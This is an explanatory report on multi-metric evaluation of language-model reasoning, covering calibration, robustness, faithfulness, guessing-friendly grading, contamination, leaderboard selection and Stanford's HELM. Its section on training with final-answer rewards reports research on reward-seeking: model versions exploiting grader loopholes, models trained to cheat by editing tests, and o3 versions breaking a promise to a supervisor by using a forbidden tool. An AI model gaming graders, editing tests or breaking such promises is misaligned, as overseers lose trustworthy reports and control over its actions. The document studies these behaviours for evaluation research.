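# Multi-dimensional evaluation reporting for language model reasoning: accuracy, calibration, robustness and transparency

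## What does a single score on a reasoning test leave out?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Its developers or outside testers measure how well it reasons by giving it questions that take several steps to work out, in subjects such as mathematics, science or law, and comparing its final answers with known ones. They usually report a single number, accuracy, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly. Accuracy is the first thing to ask for, but it is based on marking each answer "correct" or "incorrect", and "correct" means only that the model's final answer matched the known one.

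### From question to score

A scenario is a use case turned into a set of test items, such as competition mathematics or legal questions. A metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs on a scenario into a number, and accuracy is one of many. This usage follows *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the founding paper of Stanford's HELM project, which scored models on seven kinds of metric.

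Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how a professional tester works. The firm sends the model a prompt with the question and instructions for answering, but no worked examples. The model writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text between the question and the final answer, and then gives its answer. The firm compares that answer with an answer key, scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and divides the total by the number of attempts.

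A score depends partly on chance. The firm normally runs reasoning models at a "temperature" of 0.6, a setting that adds some randomness to the choice of words, so the same model can answer the same question differently the next time. The firm asks each question three or five times on some tests and pools the results, but only once on others.

The language models that matter most here are reasoning models, which *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes as models that write out explicit traces, often many steps long, before they answer. Some models do this only when the prompt asks for it, while others, such as OpenAI's o1, learned to do it in training.

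If the key has "15" and the model writes "fifteen kilometres per hour", a program that looks for identical text will reject a right answer. Anything that judges an answer or a reasoning trace is a verifier. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four kinds: a check for identical text, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, a second language model that replies yes or no, and, for programming questions, a run of the model's code against test cases. The researchers withheld the reasoning trace from the language model judge to avoid biasing it, which is sensible but prevents the judge from detecting a bad derivation. Other verifiers can detect one, and *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes trained verifiers that score the reasoning process from those that score outcomes.

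### Where accuracy stands in late 2026

The best-known hard test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created it because models already scored above 90% on popular older tests, which left little room to measure progress (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026).

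The room for improvement on the new exam has shrunk quickly. On 1 April 2025 the best model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) leaderboard scored 18.57%. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 64.5% with outside tools, according to a table that R&D World (2026) drew from Anthropic's figures. The two scores come from different conditions, so the difference is only a rough measure of progress, but the conditions alone could not explain a rise of that size. Models have already saturated older tests, and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped one of them, the scientific reasoning test GPQA Diamond, from its main index for that reason.

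In October the firm also replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 68% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 64%. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning half. The whole difference came from the knowledge half, where Claude scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. A reader who saw only the totals would probably conclude that Claude reasons slightly better. Since each model answered each question once, sampling error alone adds an uncertainty of about three points either way to each total.

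A score also depends on who ran the test, and how. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but they have three different, valid scores on Humanity's Last Exam. In the R&D World table, Mythos 5 has 64.5% with tools and 59.0% without them. Artificial Analysis ran its own test of Fable 5 and got 55.5%. An older model, Opus 4.8, was used as a fallback in that run, which may explain part of the gap.

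Whether models can solve hard problems is no longer the most pressing question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google DeepMind, tests models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they got credit only for succeeding across repeated runs and close variants of a prompt.

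That drop looks worse than it would be in ordinary use, for two reasons. The seed questions were easy, but the team kept only those that at least one model in a trial panel had failed at least once. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which is not quite a failure of reasoning. Even so, a model that looks nearly perfect on single attempts can be noticeably less dependable than those results suggest.

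### One word problem, five misleading marks

Suppose a school arithmetic problem asks for the average speed of a cyclist who rides for 2 hours at 10 km/h and then for 2 hours at 20 km/h. The cyclist covers 20 km and then 40 km, which makes 60 km in 4 hours, so the answer is 15 km/h. A model that answers 15 gets the mark, but that mark could mislead in at least five ways.

A single score doesn't show which correct answers were guesses. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Scale Labs counts 24% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam as multiple choice. If each had five options, guessing on those alone would add nearly 5 points to the score for the whole exam. Thirteen of the models on the April 2025 leaderboard scored about that much, between 3.8% and 5.6%, and it is hard to say how much reasoning went into those scores. Guessing cannot explain a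 score in the sixties, though it can still explain individual correct answers within it.

Perhaps the model did work the answer out, and added that it was 99% certain. That certainty does no harm on this question, but if the model claims 99% certainty for every answer and is right 70 times in 100, a user can't tell which 30 answers to check. Another model with the same accuracy might state high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong, which would make it far more useful.

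The same ride can also be described as 20 km at 10 km/h followed by 40 km at 20 km/h. Each leg still takes 2 hours, and the average speed is still 15 km/h. But a model trained on many textbook problems about distances may use the formula for two *equal* distances and answer 13.3. A test that contains only the first wording would not reveal this error.

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose a cyclist rides for 2 hours at 10 km/h and 2 hours at 20 km/h, and the model finds the average speed by averaging the two speeds to get 15 km/h. The answer is correct, but the method works only because the two legs take the same time, a condition missing from the model's trace. If the second leg lasted 3 hours, the cyclist would cover 80 km in 5 hours, an average of 16 km/h, but the same method would still give 15.

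Finally, the answer key may be wrong. If whoever wrote it used the equal-distance formula by mistake and put down 13.3, a model that makes the same mistake gets credit and one that reasons properly does not.

Faulty answer keys are common enough to matter. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts review all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, using repeated attempts by several models as a cross-check. They confirmed 668 items without changes, repaired 1,143, and set aside 689 as uncertain. Some of the repairs were to questions that were ambiguous or lacked a necessary assumption. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original problem or answer was wrong, so the faults had mostly made scores too low. However, the reviewers used model answers to help decide which items looked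 suspicious, which may bias the revised exam towards answers that models tend to give. Even so, nobody knows what score a perfect reasoner would get on the original exam.

Errors that *give* models marks are harder to find. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question on which at most one model had matched the key. The review found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One key gave "neither type of inference" where the right answer was "population inference". This kind of search works well when models disagree with a wrong key, but it will miss the cyclist problem with 13.3 in the key if most of the models make the same mistake.

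### What else to measure, and what to call it

Accuracy leaves out information needed in each of the five cases. Consistency is how often a model gives the same outcome when the same item is run again, and a model that reached 15 by guessing tends to do badly on it. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness is how well performance holds when the question changes in ways that should not matter, or that should change the answer in a known way, as with the longer second leg of the ride. Process fidelity is whether the steps in the trace are correct and support the answer, and whether the trace reflects what led the model there. Verifier agreement is how often independent verifiers reach the same verdict, corrected for chance, and low agreement on an item is a reason to check its answer key. Transparency is disclosure of enough prompts, outputs,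 settings and scoring rules for others to check a result, and without it they could not start to reconcile 55.5%, 59.0% and 64.5%.

Most of these names are in general use. "Process fidelity" and "verifier agreement" are not settled terms, and serve here as umbrella names.

Papers on language model reasoning use "faithfulness" to mean different things. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes faithful reasoning as logically valid reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires faithful reasoning to follow a correct procedure that causally affects the answer, so that altering the reasoning would alter the answer. In *ReFIne* (2025), a faithful trace is one that reflects the actual process, while a model's check on the rigour of its own steps falls under "reliability", along with calibrated confidence. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in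 LLMs* (2026) does not assume that traces are faithful, and checks instead for steps that contradict each other.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, draws the clearest distinction between the faithfulness and validity of a trace. A trace is faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, whether or not its steps are valid. If a model averages the cyclist's two speeds and says so, its trace is faithful but uses a bad rule. If it averages the speeds but writes out the correct calculation, 60 km over 4 hours, the trace is sound but misreports how the model got to 15. From here on, "step validity" means the soundness of the steps, and "faithfulness" means how well the trace matches what led the model to its answer.

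"Agreement" has a similar problem. *LatentWeave* (2026) defines it as the fraction of items on which a verifier matches a "gold" judgment, which the researchers treat as the truth. Over 400 items, it ranged from 0.75 for a completeness verifier to 0.91 for a correctness verifier. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), which studies image descriptions, uses Cohen's kappa to compare three language model judges with the majority view of human annotators. Kappa discounts matches due to chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The judges scored between 0.89 and 0.92.

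Both papers measure verifiers against a reference, whereas verifier agreement, as used here, compares verifiers with each other. It can therefore be used where no trustworthy reference exists, as is often the case for questions as hard as those on Humanity's Last Exam. However, two verifiers can agree and both be wrong, just as a model and a faulty key can both arrive at 13.3.

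## Why can optimising one number make reasoning brittle?

Developers often use a score as a target. They train a model until its score rises, compare several versions, and keep the one that scored best. Reasoning is brittle when it works under test conditions but fails once those conditions change. For example, a model may give 15 km/h for the cyclist's ride but go wrong if the second leg lasts 3 hours instead of 2. The argument that aiming at accuracy can produce brittle reasoning has three premises.

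1. A score captures only part of what people want from a model.
2. Training or selection pushes on that part alone.
3. The rest does not improve by itself. It can stagnate because nothing rewards it, or get worse because giving it up is a cheap way to raise the score.

If all three are true, a rising score overstates how much the model has improved.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since hardly anyone needs a model to answer old exam questions. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that people care about standard benchmarks only because of an unspoken promise that the results will transfer to some other problem, usually one that nobody has specified.

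The argument is a version of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in writing about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A weaker claim is enough here. A score can lose some of its value as evidence and still be useful, and how much it loses depends on how people pursue it.

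### Grading that rewards guessing

Most reasoning tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right. Giving that answer earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns 0.

Adam Kalai and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model maximising its expected score never abstains on a test that gives credit only for accepted answers. However unsure the model is about which answers the grader will accept, at least one has some chance of credit, and abstaining has none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that grade this way, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench.

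Outside a test, a wrong answer often costs more than no answer. A penalty can build that cost into the score. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

points. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A tester who wants answering to pay only above some level of confidence *t* can set *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solve for *k*, which gives

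*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Ordinary grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero and any guess that might be right raises the expected score. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. That corresponds to a threshold of 20%, the chance of guessing correctly at random, so blind guessing gained nothing on average.

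The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. A more cautious model gets 65 right and 5 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 30. The first model is more accurate, at 70% to 65%. But with a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the first model scores 70 − 90 = −20 and the cautious model scores 65 − 15 = 50. A developer who picks models by accuracy would keep the one that gives six times as many wrong answers.

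The penalty works only if the model is told about it, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the test's instructions. The model also needs a decent estimate of its chance of being right, which developers can train for separately. The proof shows which behaviour earns the most points. It does not establish how much of the bluffing in current models comes from how they are graded, though a developer who uses the same grading rule as a training reward directly encourages guessing.

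### Training on final answers

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is often an automatic verifier that checks only the final answer or the finished code.

A grader of this kind does not constrain the steps. On the cyclist's original ride, averaging the two speeds earns the same full reward as dividing 60 km by 4 hours. If the model already averages speeds more often than it divides distance by time, training rewards averaging more often, which makes it more common still. The research group Geodesic studies such "rich-get-richer dynamics" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

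Adding rides with unequal times would correct this habit, because averaging the speeds would then lose marks. It is harder to stop a model from learning to please the grader, because that habit is rewarded on every problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that language model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Training with such a judge rewards answers for looking right. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained models on four games with built-in loopholes, such as a flawed proxy metric or a model's evaluation of itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

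Most of the time, though, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its users want, because the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduces a way to distinguish them. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where a "belief" is information that the model has absorbed and acts on. The method changes that belief and measures how much the behaviour changes.

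The researchers began with a harmless choice of programming style. A programmer can build a list in one line, with a "list comprehension", or in several lines, with a "for-loop", and both are correct. The researchers made two copies of a model. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers describing a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Then both copies wrote code, and the researchers subtracted one rate of comprehensions from the other:

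grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops − rate when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents have to describe both sets of preferences, because otherwise a model might treat the two as the same and follow the grader's in order to serve users.

The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They tested three style choices on 14 sets of coding tasks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three grew during training. When the documents set users, leadership and the law against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the models had not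 simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

The researchers then tested a consequential choice, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its coding task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents it had read described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it break the promise less often.

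*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, gives a plainer example. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Further tests suggest that the method measures something real. Højmark and colleagues tried it on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in one model, compared with 33 in the version without that training. In the other it was 15 points, compared with 2.

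It is less clear how far the o3 result generalises, because it comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four main task sets. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear, which could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking or that the invented documents did not work as well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that this would make a null result on a new model ambiguous. Training on final answers seems able to produce reward-seeking, but probably does not always do so.

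Researchers are starting to develop a theory of when to expect this brittleness. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post that works through a toy model, predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A language model can do well on a task through a skill specific to that task, or by working out what the grader rewards. If there is only one kind of task, the model may learn the specific skill quickly and come to rely on it. When training covers many kinds of task, practice at working out what the grader rewards on one can carry over to all the others. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking became dominant once the tasks were varied enough, provided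 that it gave some advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the specific skills did. The simulations rely on several assumptions described in the post as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly never helps a model that is reasoning about the grader. A reader of the post also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking, so variety should help honest general skills too.

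If the prediction is right, developers who vary the training to fix a model that has learned to average speeds may encourage it to learn about its grader instead.

### Known tests and leaked questions

A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the test items, a problem called contamination. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many test questions appear with their answers. A contaminated model might answer 15 to the cyclist problem because that number followed the same words in its training text. That answer would be wrong if the second leg were changed to 3 hours.

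The best check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word. The strongest models showed little or no drop. Contamination had inflated some scores, but even the models with the largest drops had learned enough arithmetic to solve many of the new problems.

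Keeping the questions secret prevents direct leaks, but developers can still tune a model to the test if they can see its scores. For example, a team might try twenty mixtures of training data and keep the one that scores best. After many rounds of this, the model may suit the test's topics, wording and answer format better than it suits the broader subject. New questions by the same writers might not expose the problem because they would share those features, so a tester would have to vary the topics, wording and format.

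### Publishing the best of many

Picking the best of several scores can inflate the reported result even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants of a model, and each score is the variant's true ability plus some luck, with a standard error (the typical size of the luck) of 1 point. If the luck is normally distributed and independent for each variant, and the company publishes the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With two variants the average excess is about 0.6 points, and with a hundred it is about 2.5.

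The standard error of the top score on HLE-Diamond is about 1.5 points, so the best of ten equally able variants would score a little over 2 points too high. The effect is often smaller in practice, because variants tested on the same questions share some of their luck, and if they differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real. Retesting the winner on new questions removes the excess, as long as the company publishes the second score instead of the first.

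*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. Some companies had privately tested many variants there and published only the best. Meta alone tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. If those variants had been equally good and their scores had independent errors, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high. The study also found that the site showed companies' closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, so those companies collected more data on what voters like. The site's operators disputed some of the figures. Singh and colleagues thought the problems had probably built up gradually on what began as an academic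 project, and they sent the operators their recommendations before publishing.

Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case. Meta announced it with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place, but the score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and they changed their rules. The downloadable version joined the ranking a few days later, in around 32nd place.

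Luck in selecting among 27 variants is unlikely to explain a fall of that size. The experimental version was a different model, tuned to please the Arena's voters, so selection and tuning to a known test probably both contributed. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that rankings like this measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers. That seems too broad, since voters can often tell when an answer is wrong, but it fits Maverick fairly well.

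### When optimising one number works

Developers have also made models far better at reasoning by optimising for correct answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct final answers and for following a required format. The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

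Some qualities that DeepSeek did not reward also improved. The traces grew longer, and the model began to recheck its steps and try a different approach when one failed. The third premise, that unmeasured qualities do not improve by themselves, is therefore false here. Checking your work is one of the best ways to get a hard competition problem right, so rewarding right answers also indirectly rewarded checking.

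R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read and sometimes switched languages partway through, because training did not reward readability. DeepSeek addressed this in its next model partly by adding a reward for keeping to one language, and found that the language reward slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero's training had improved self-checking but left readability poor, and the accuracy figure did not reflect either.

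The second premise is also weaker in practice, because companies rarely use accuracy alone to train a model they intend to release. The versions of o3 that sided with the grader had not yet been through safety training, unlike the released model. They are still relevant, because safety training also uses graders, and Højmark and colleagues worry that a reward-seeking model would mainly learn what those graders reward.

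The first premise nearly fails in formal mathematics, where a program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. A model can't get credit for a bad derivation that happens to reach a true conclusion, so the score covers most of what a mathematician wants from a proof. It mainly leaves out whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Few other subjects have such a strict verifier. Legal questions and word problems are usually checked by comparing final answers, so a shortcut that is easier to learn than the real method can survive training as long as both give the same answers on the test questions.

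## How does HELM report many metrics over many scenarios?

Publishing several scores is the obvious remedy if a single score leaves out too much and encourages tuning. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models did this on a large scale when it launched HELM in November 2022. HELM gave each model a grid of scores, with a row for each scenario and a column for each metric, whereas earlier benchmarks gave a single score or a list of accuracies on different tests.

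HELM also addressed the more basic problem that nobody could compare the models of the time. Liang and colleagues chose 16 core scenarios and found that earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of them. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic's Anthropic-LM had no evaluation datasets in common, and a few models had no public results.

HELM's 2022 scores are still useful as examples of what a grid of scenarios and metrics can show, but they describe no model that anyone would choose today. The best of the 30 models solved 52.1% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, which stopped being a hard test long ago.

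### Making a long list and cutting it

Liang and colleagues started from a list of what they might want to test, whereas most benchmarks start from existing datasets. They described each possible scenario by its task, its language and its domain, meaning what kind of text it is, who wrote it and when. For example, a scenario could be answering questions in English about clinical notes that doctors write today. They took the tasks from the research areas of a large conference on language processing. From the topics that AI conferences invite papers on, they compiled a list of 32 qualities people want from a model, including accuracy, fairness, privacy, creativity and morality.

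HELM then keeps only English tasks that ordinary users meet directly: question answering, information retrieval (ranking passages by how well they answer a query), summarisation, sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, and a mixed group of other classification tasks. It aims to cover the tasks and the domains, but not every combination of the two. This saves a great deal of work but risks missing a problem that appears only in one combination, such as toxicity detection on text by a marginalised group.

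HELM used a stricter rule to choose which qualities to measure. A tester had to be able to measure each quality by sending text in and reading the text and probabilities that come out, without relying on knowledge of how the developer built the model, its internal structure, or the product and society around it. Seven of the 32 qualities passed: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and the efficiency of producing answers. Interpretability failed because it requires a look inside the model, explainability because it requires a model with a particular structure, and transparency because it depends on the wider system. HELM made a partial exception for the energy and emissions of training, which it estimated where developers had published enough detail.

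The rule was practical, since companies offered many of the models only through a paid interface. But it selects qualities by how easy they are to measure, so a quality without a column may still be important. Faithfulness is a good example for reasoning, because what led a model to its answer is partly a question about its internal workings. Step validity would pass the rule, since a reasoning trace is model output, but HELM had no column for it.

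The HELM team wrote a long list before cutting it down, so it could easily identify and publish what it had left out. The benchmark had no languages other than English, no medical, financial or educational text, and no measure of what a model is like to use. A benchmark that starts from a collection of datasets has no such list that would show what is missing.

HELM ran every model on every scenario under the same conditions, except where technical problems prevented it. Deciding what counted as the same conditions was the hardest part of the design.

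### One anatomy question, from text to score

HELM divides every test into a scenario, an adaptation and a metric. Each item in a scenario has an input and some reference answers. Adaptation is the procedure for getting a general-purpose model to answer those items. HELM always adapted models by prompting, though further training would also count as adaptation.

Liang and colleagues illustrate this with an item from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The question is which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, which is marked as correct.

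To adapt the model, the tester writes a prompt that opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Up to five solved examples follow, then the new question, its options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The tester sets the temperature to 0, so that the model gives its most likely reply, and limits that reply to one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model can therefore answer "D" but can't write out a reasoning trace.

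A tester could also adapt the model to the same item without answer letters, by showing it the question with one option at a time and checking which option it assigns the highest probability.

Finally, the tester computes the metrics. "D" matches the reference, so the item scores 1 for accuracy. The tester also records the probability the model assigned to its answer, for calibration, and times the reply, for efficiency. For robustness, the tester repeats the question with small changes such as misspellings and counts the worst result. For fairness, the tester does the same with changes to dialect or to words that indicate race or gender.

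In the paper's illustration, the model's accuracy on the anatomy questions is 0.571. It falls to 0.551 under misspellings and similar changes, and to 0.524 under the fairness changes. The calibration error is 0.221, which means that the model's confidence typically differs from its real success rate by about 22 percentage points. Readers could not learn this from accuracy alone.

### The grid and its empty cells

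With 16 core scenarios and 7 metrics the grid has 112 cells, and HELM filled 98 of them, or 87.5%.

| Task | Core scenarios | Accuracy | Calibration | Robustness | Fairness | Bias | Toxicity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, mostly free text | NaturalQuestions (with and without a source text), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
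| Question answering, multiple choice | HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (two versions) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | yes | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Classification | IMDB, CivilComments, RAFT | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Eight of the 14 empty cells are for bias and toxicity on the multiple-choice tests. HELM measures both in text that the model writes, and a model that only picks an option writes none. The other six are for calibration, robustness and fairness on summarisation. The team could have computed these but doubted that the results would mean much. For example, when a tester alters a long article, it is unclear how the ideal summary should change.

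Some of the filled cells are more informative than others. HELM tested changes that should alter the answer, like the longer second leg of the cyclist's ride, only on BoolQ and IMDB, because only those two came with suitable examples that people had rewritten by hand. On IMDB, where a model decides whether a film review is positive, GLM scored about 95.5%. Its score fell by 1.7 points with misspellings and similar changes, but by nearly 9 points on the rewritten reviews. The 12 robustness cells that used only changes that shouldn't alter the answer may therefore overstate how robust the models were.

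Outside the grid, HELM had 26 targeted scenarios on language, knowledge, reasoning, the memorisation of copyrighted text, disinformation, bias and toxicity. The reasoning tests included artificial puzzles, such as inferring a rule from two examples or keeping track of objects that people carry from room to room. Others were closer to real work and covered mathematics problems, programming, logic questions from the American law school entrance test, and deciding which of two court cases better supports an argument. Liang and colleagues reported accuracy for these tests and reserved the full set of metrics for the core scenarios, so HELM mostly did not apply its other metrics to multi-step reasoning.

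Even accuracy scores need careful interpretation. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model for writing programs, was the best reasoner overall. It scored 52.1% on GSM8K, compared with 35.0% for the runner-up and at most 16% for any other model. Yet the code models scored 0% on the law school questions, where guessing among the five options would have earned about 20%. A score that far below chance probably means that the models answered in a form the grader did not accept, which would make it a poor measure of their reasoning.

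### What one score would have hidden

HELM reports 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, with models from 12 organisations. The runs used about 12 billion tokens. Running the commercial models cost $38,001 at the time, and the open models took about 19,500 hours of processor time. Coverage of the core scenarios rose from 17.9% to 96.0%. The remaining 4.0% failed for technical reasons, such as models not returning usable probabilities.

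TNLG v2, a very large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-best score, 72.6%, on NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts. Under small changes to the text, its score fell about 34 points to 38.9%. Part of that drop comes from the scoring rule, which counts the worst of several results and so can only lower a score. But the same rule applied to every model, and they typically lost only 5 to 10 points on question answering. More accurate models were generally also more robust, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to expect such a large drop.

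On HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible of four endings for a short passage. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% when each ending was in a separate prompt, and 30.2% when all four were in the same prompt, which is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Both figures are correct, so a company could have quoted the higher one to promote OPT or the lower one to disparage it.

The format can also decide which of two models wins. OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice test of basic science:

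| How the model saw the options | OPT | Anthropic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| One at a time, corrected for how probable each option is on its own | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| All together, with letters | 30.9% | 69.6% |

OPT is slightly ahead in the second row and almost 39 points behind in the third. Using one format for every model makes a comparison consistent without making it fair to each model. A tester could instead give each model its best format, which would put Anthropic-LM 11 points ahead. However, this favours the model whose prompt the tester has worked on longest.

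Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration either. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA (correlation above 0.8) but had larger calibration errors on HellaSwag (correlation above 0.85), although both are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Bommasani, Liang and Lee add in *Language Models are Changing AI*, the post that launched HELM, that the relationship can change with how the models are prompted. The contrast may therefore come partly from the prompts as well as the questions.

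Higher accuracy sometimes came with a harm. BBQ, one of the targeted scenarios, asks questions about people from different social groups. Some of these questions are ambiguous because the text does not give enough information to answer them. The three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to the ambiguous questions leaned towards common prejudices.

### Choosing a model from the grid

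Liang and colleagues advise readers to decide which scenarios and metrics matter for their purpose before looking at the scores. Suppose that in late 2022 a charity wanted a model to screen research papers for a review. If it had chosen by overall accuracy, it would have picked OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons with other models across the core scenarios.

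The closest row in the grid is RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks. Text-davinci-002 scored 66.7% on it, below GLM at 85.8%, AI21 Labs' J1-Grande at 80%, and GPT-J, a much smaller open model, at 78% or more.

The calibration and robustness columns narrow the choice. GPT-J had a calibration error of 0.457, compared with about 0.2 for most of the accurate models, so the charity could not rely on its confidence to decide which papers a person should check. J1-Grande lost nearly 10 points under misspellings and similar changes, while GLM lost 3.3. GLM looks like the best candidate.

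One of RAFT's 11 tasks is screening papers for a review. GLM scored 97.5% on it and text-davinci-002 scored 40.8%, but GLM's score may not mean it screens papers well. Several other models also scored exactly 97.5%, which is 39 out of 40. If only one paper in 40 belonged in the review, a useless model that rejected every paper would get the same score. The charity could check for this on HELM's website, where the team published every prompt and reply.

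A small charity would also have to consider cost. Anyone could download GLM, but the HELM team ran it on eight data-centre processors, which a small charity is unlikely to own. If the charity could not afford them, it might reasonably choose a less accurate model, and the grid shows how much accuracy it would give up.

### Limits that the HELM team acknowledged

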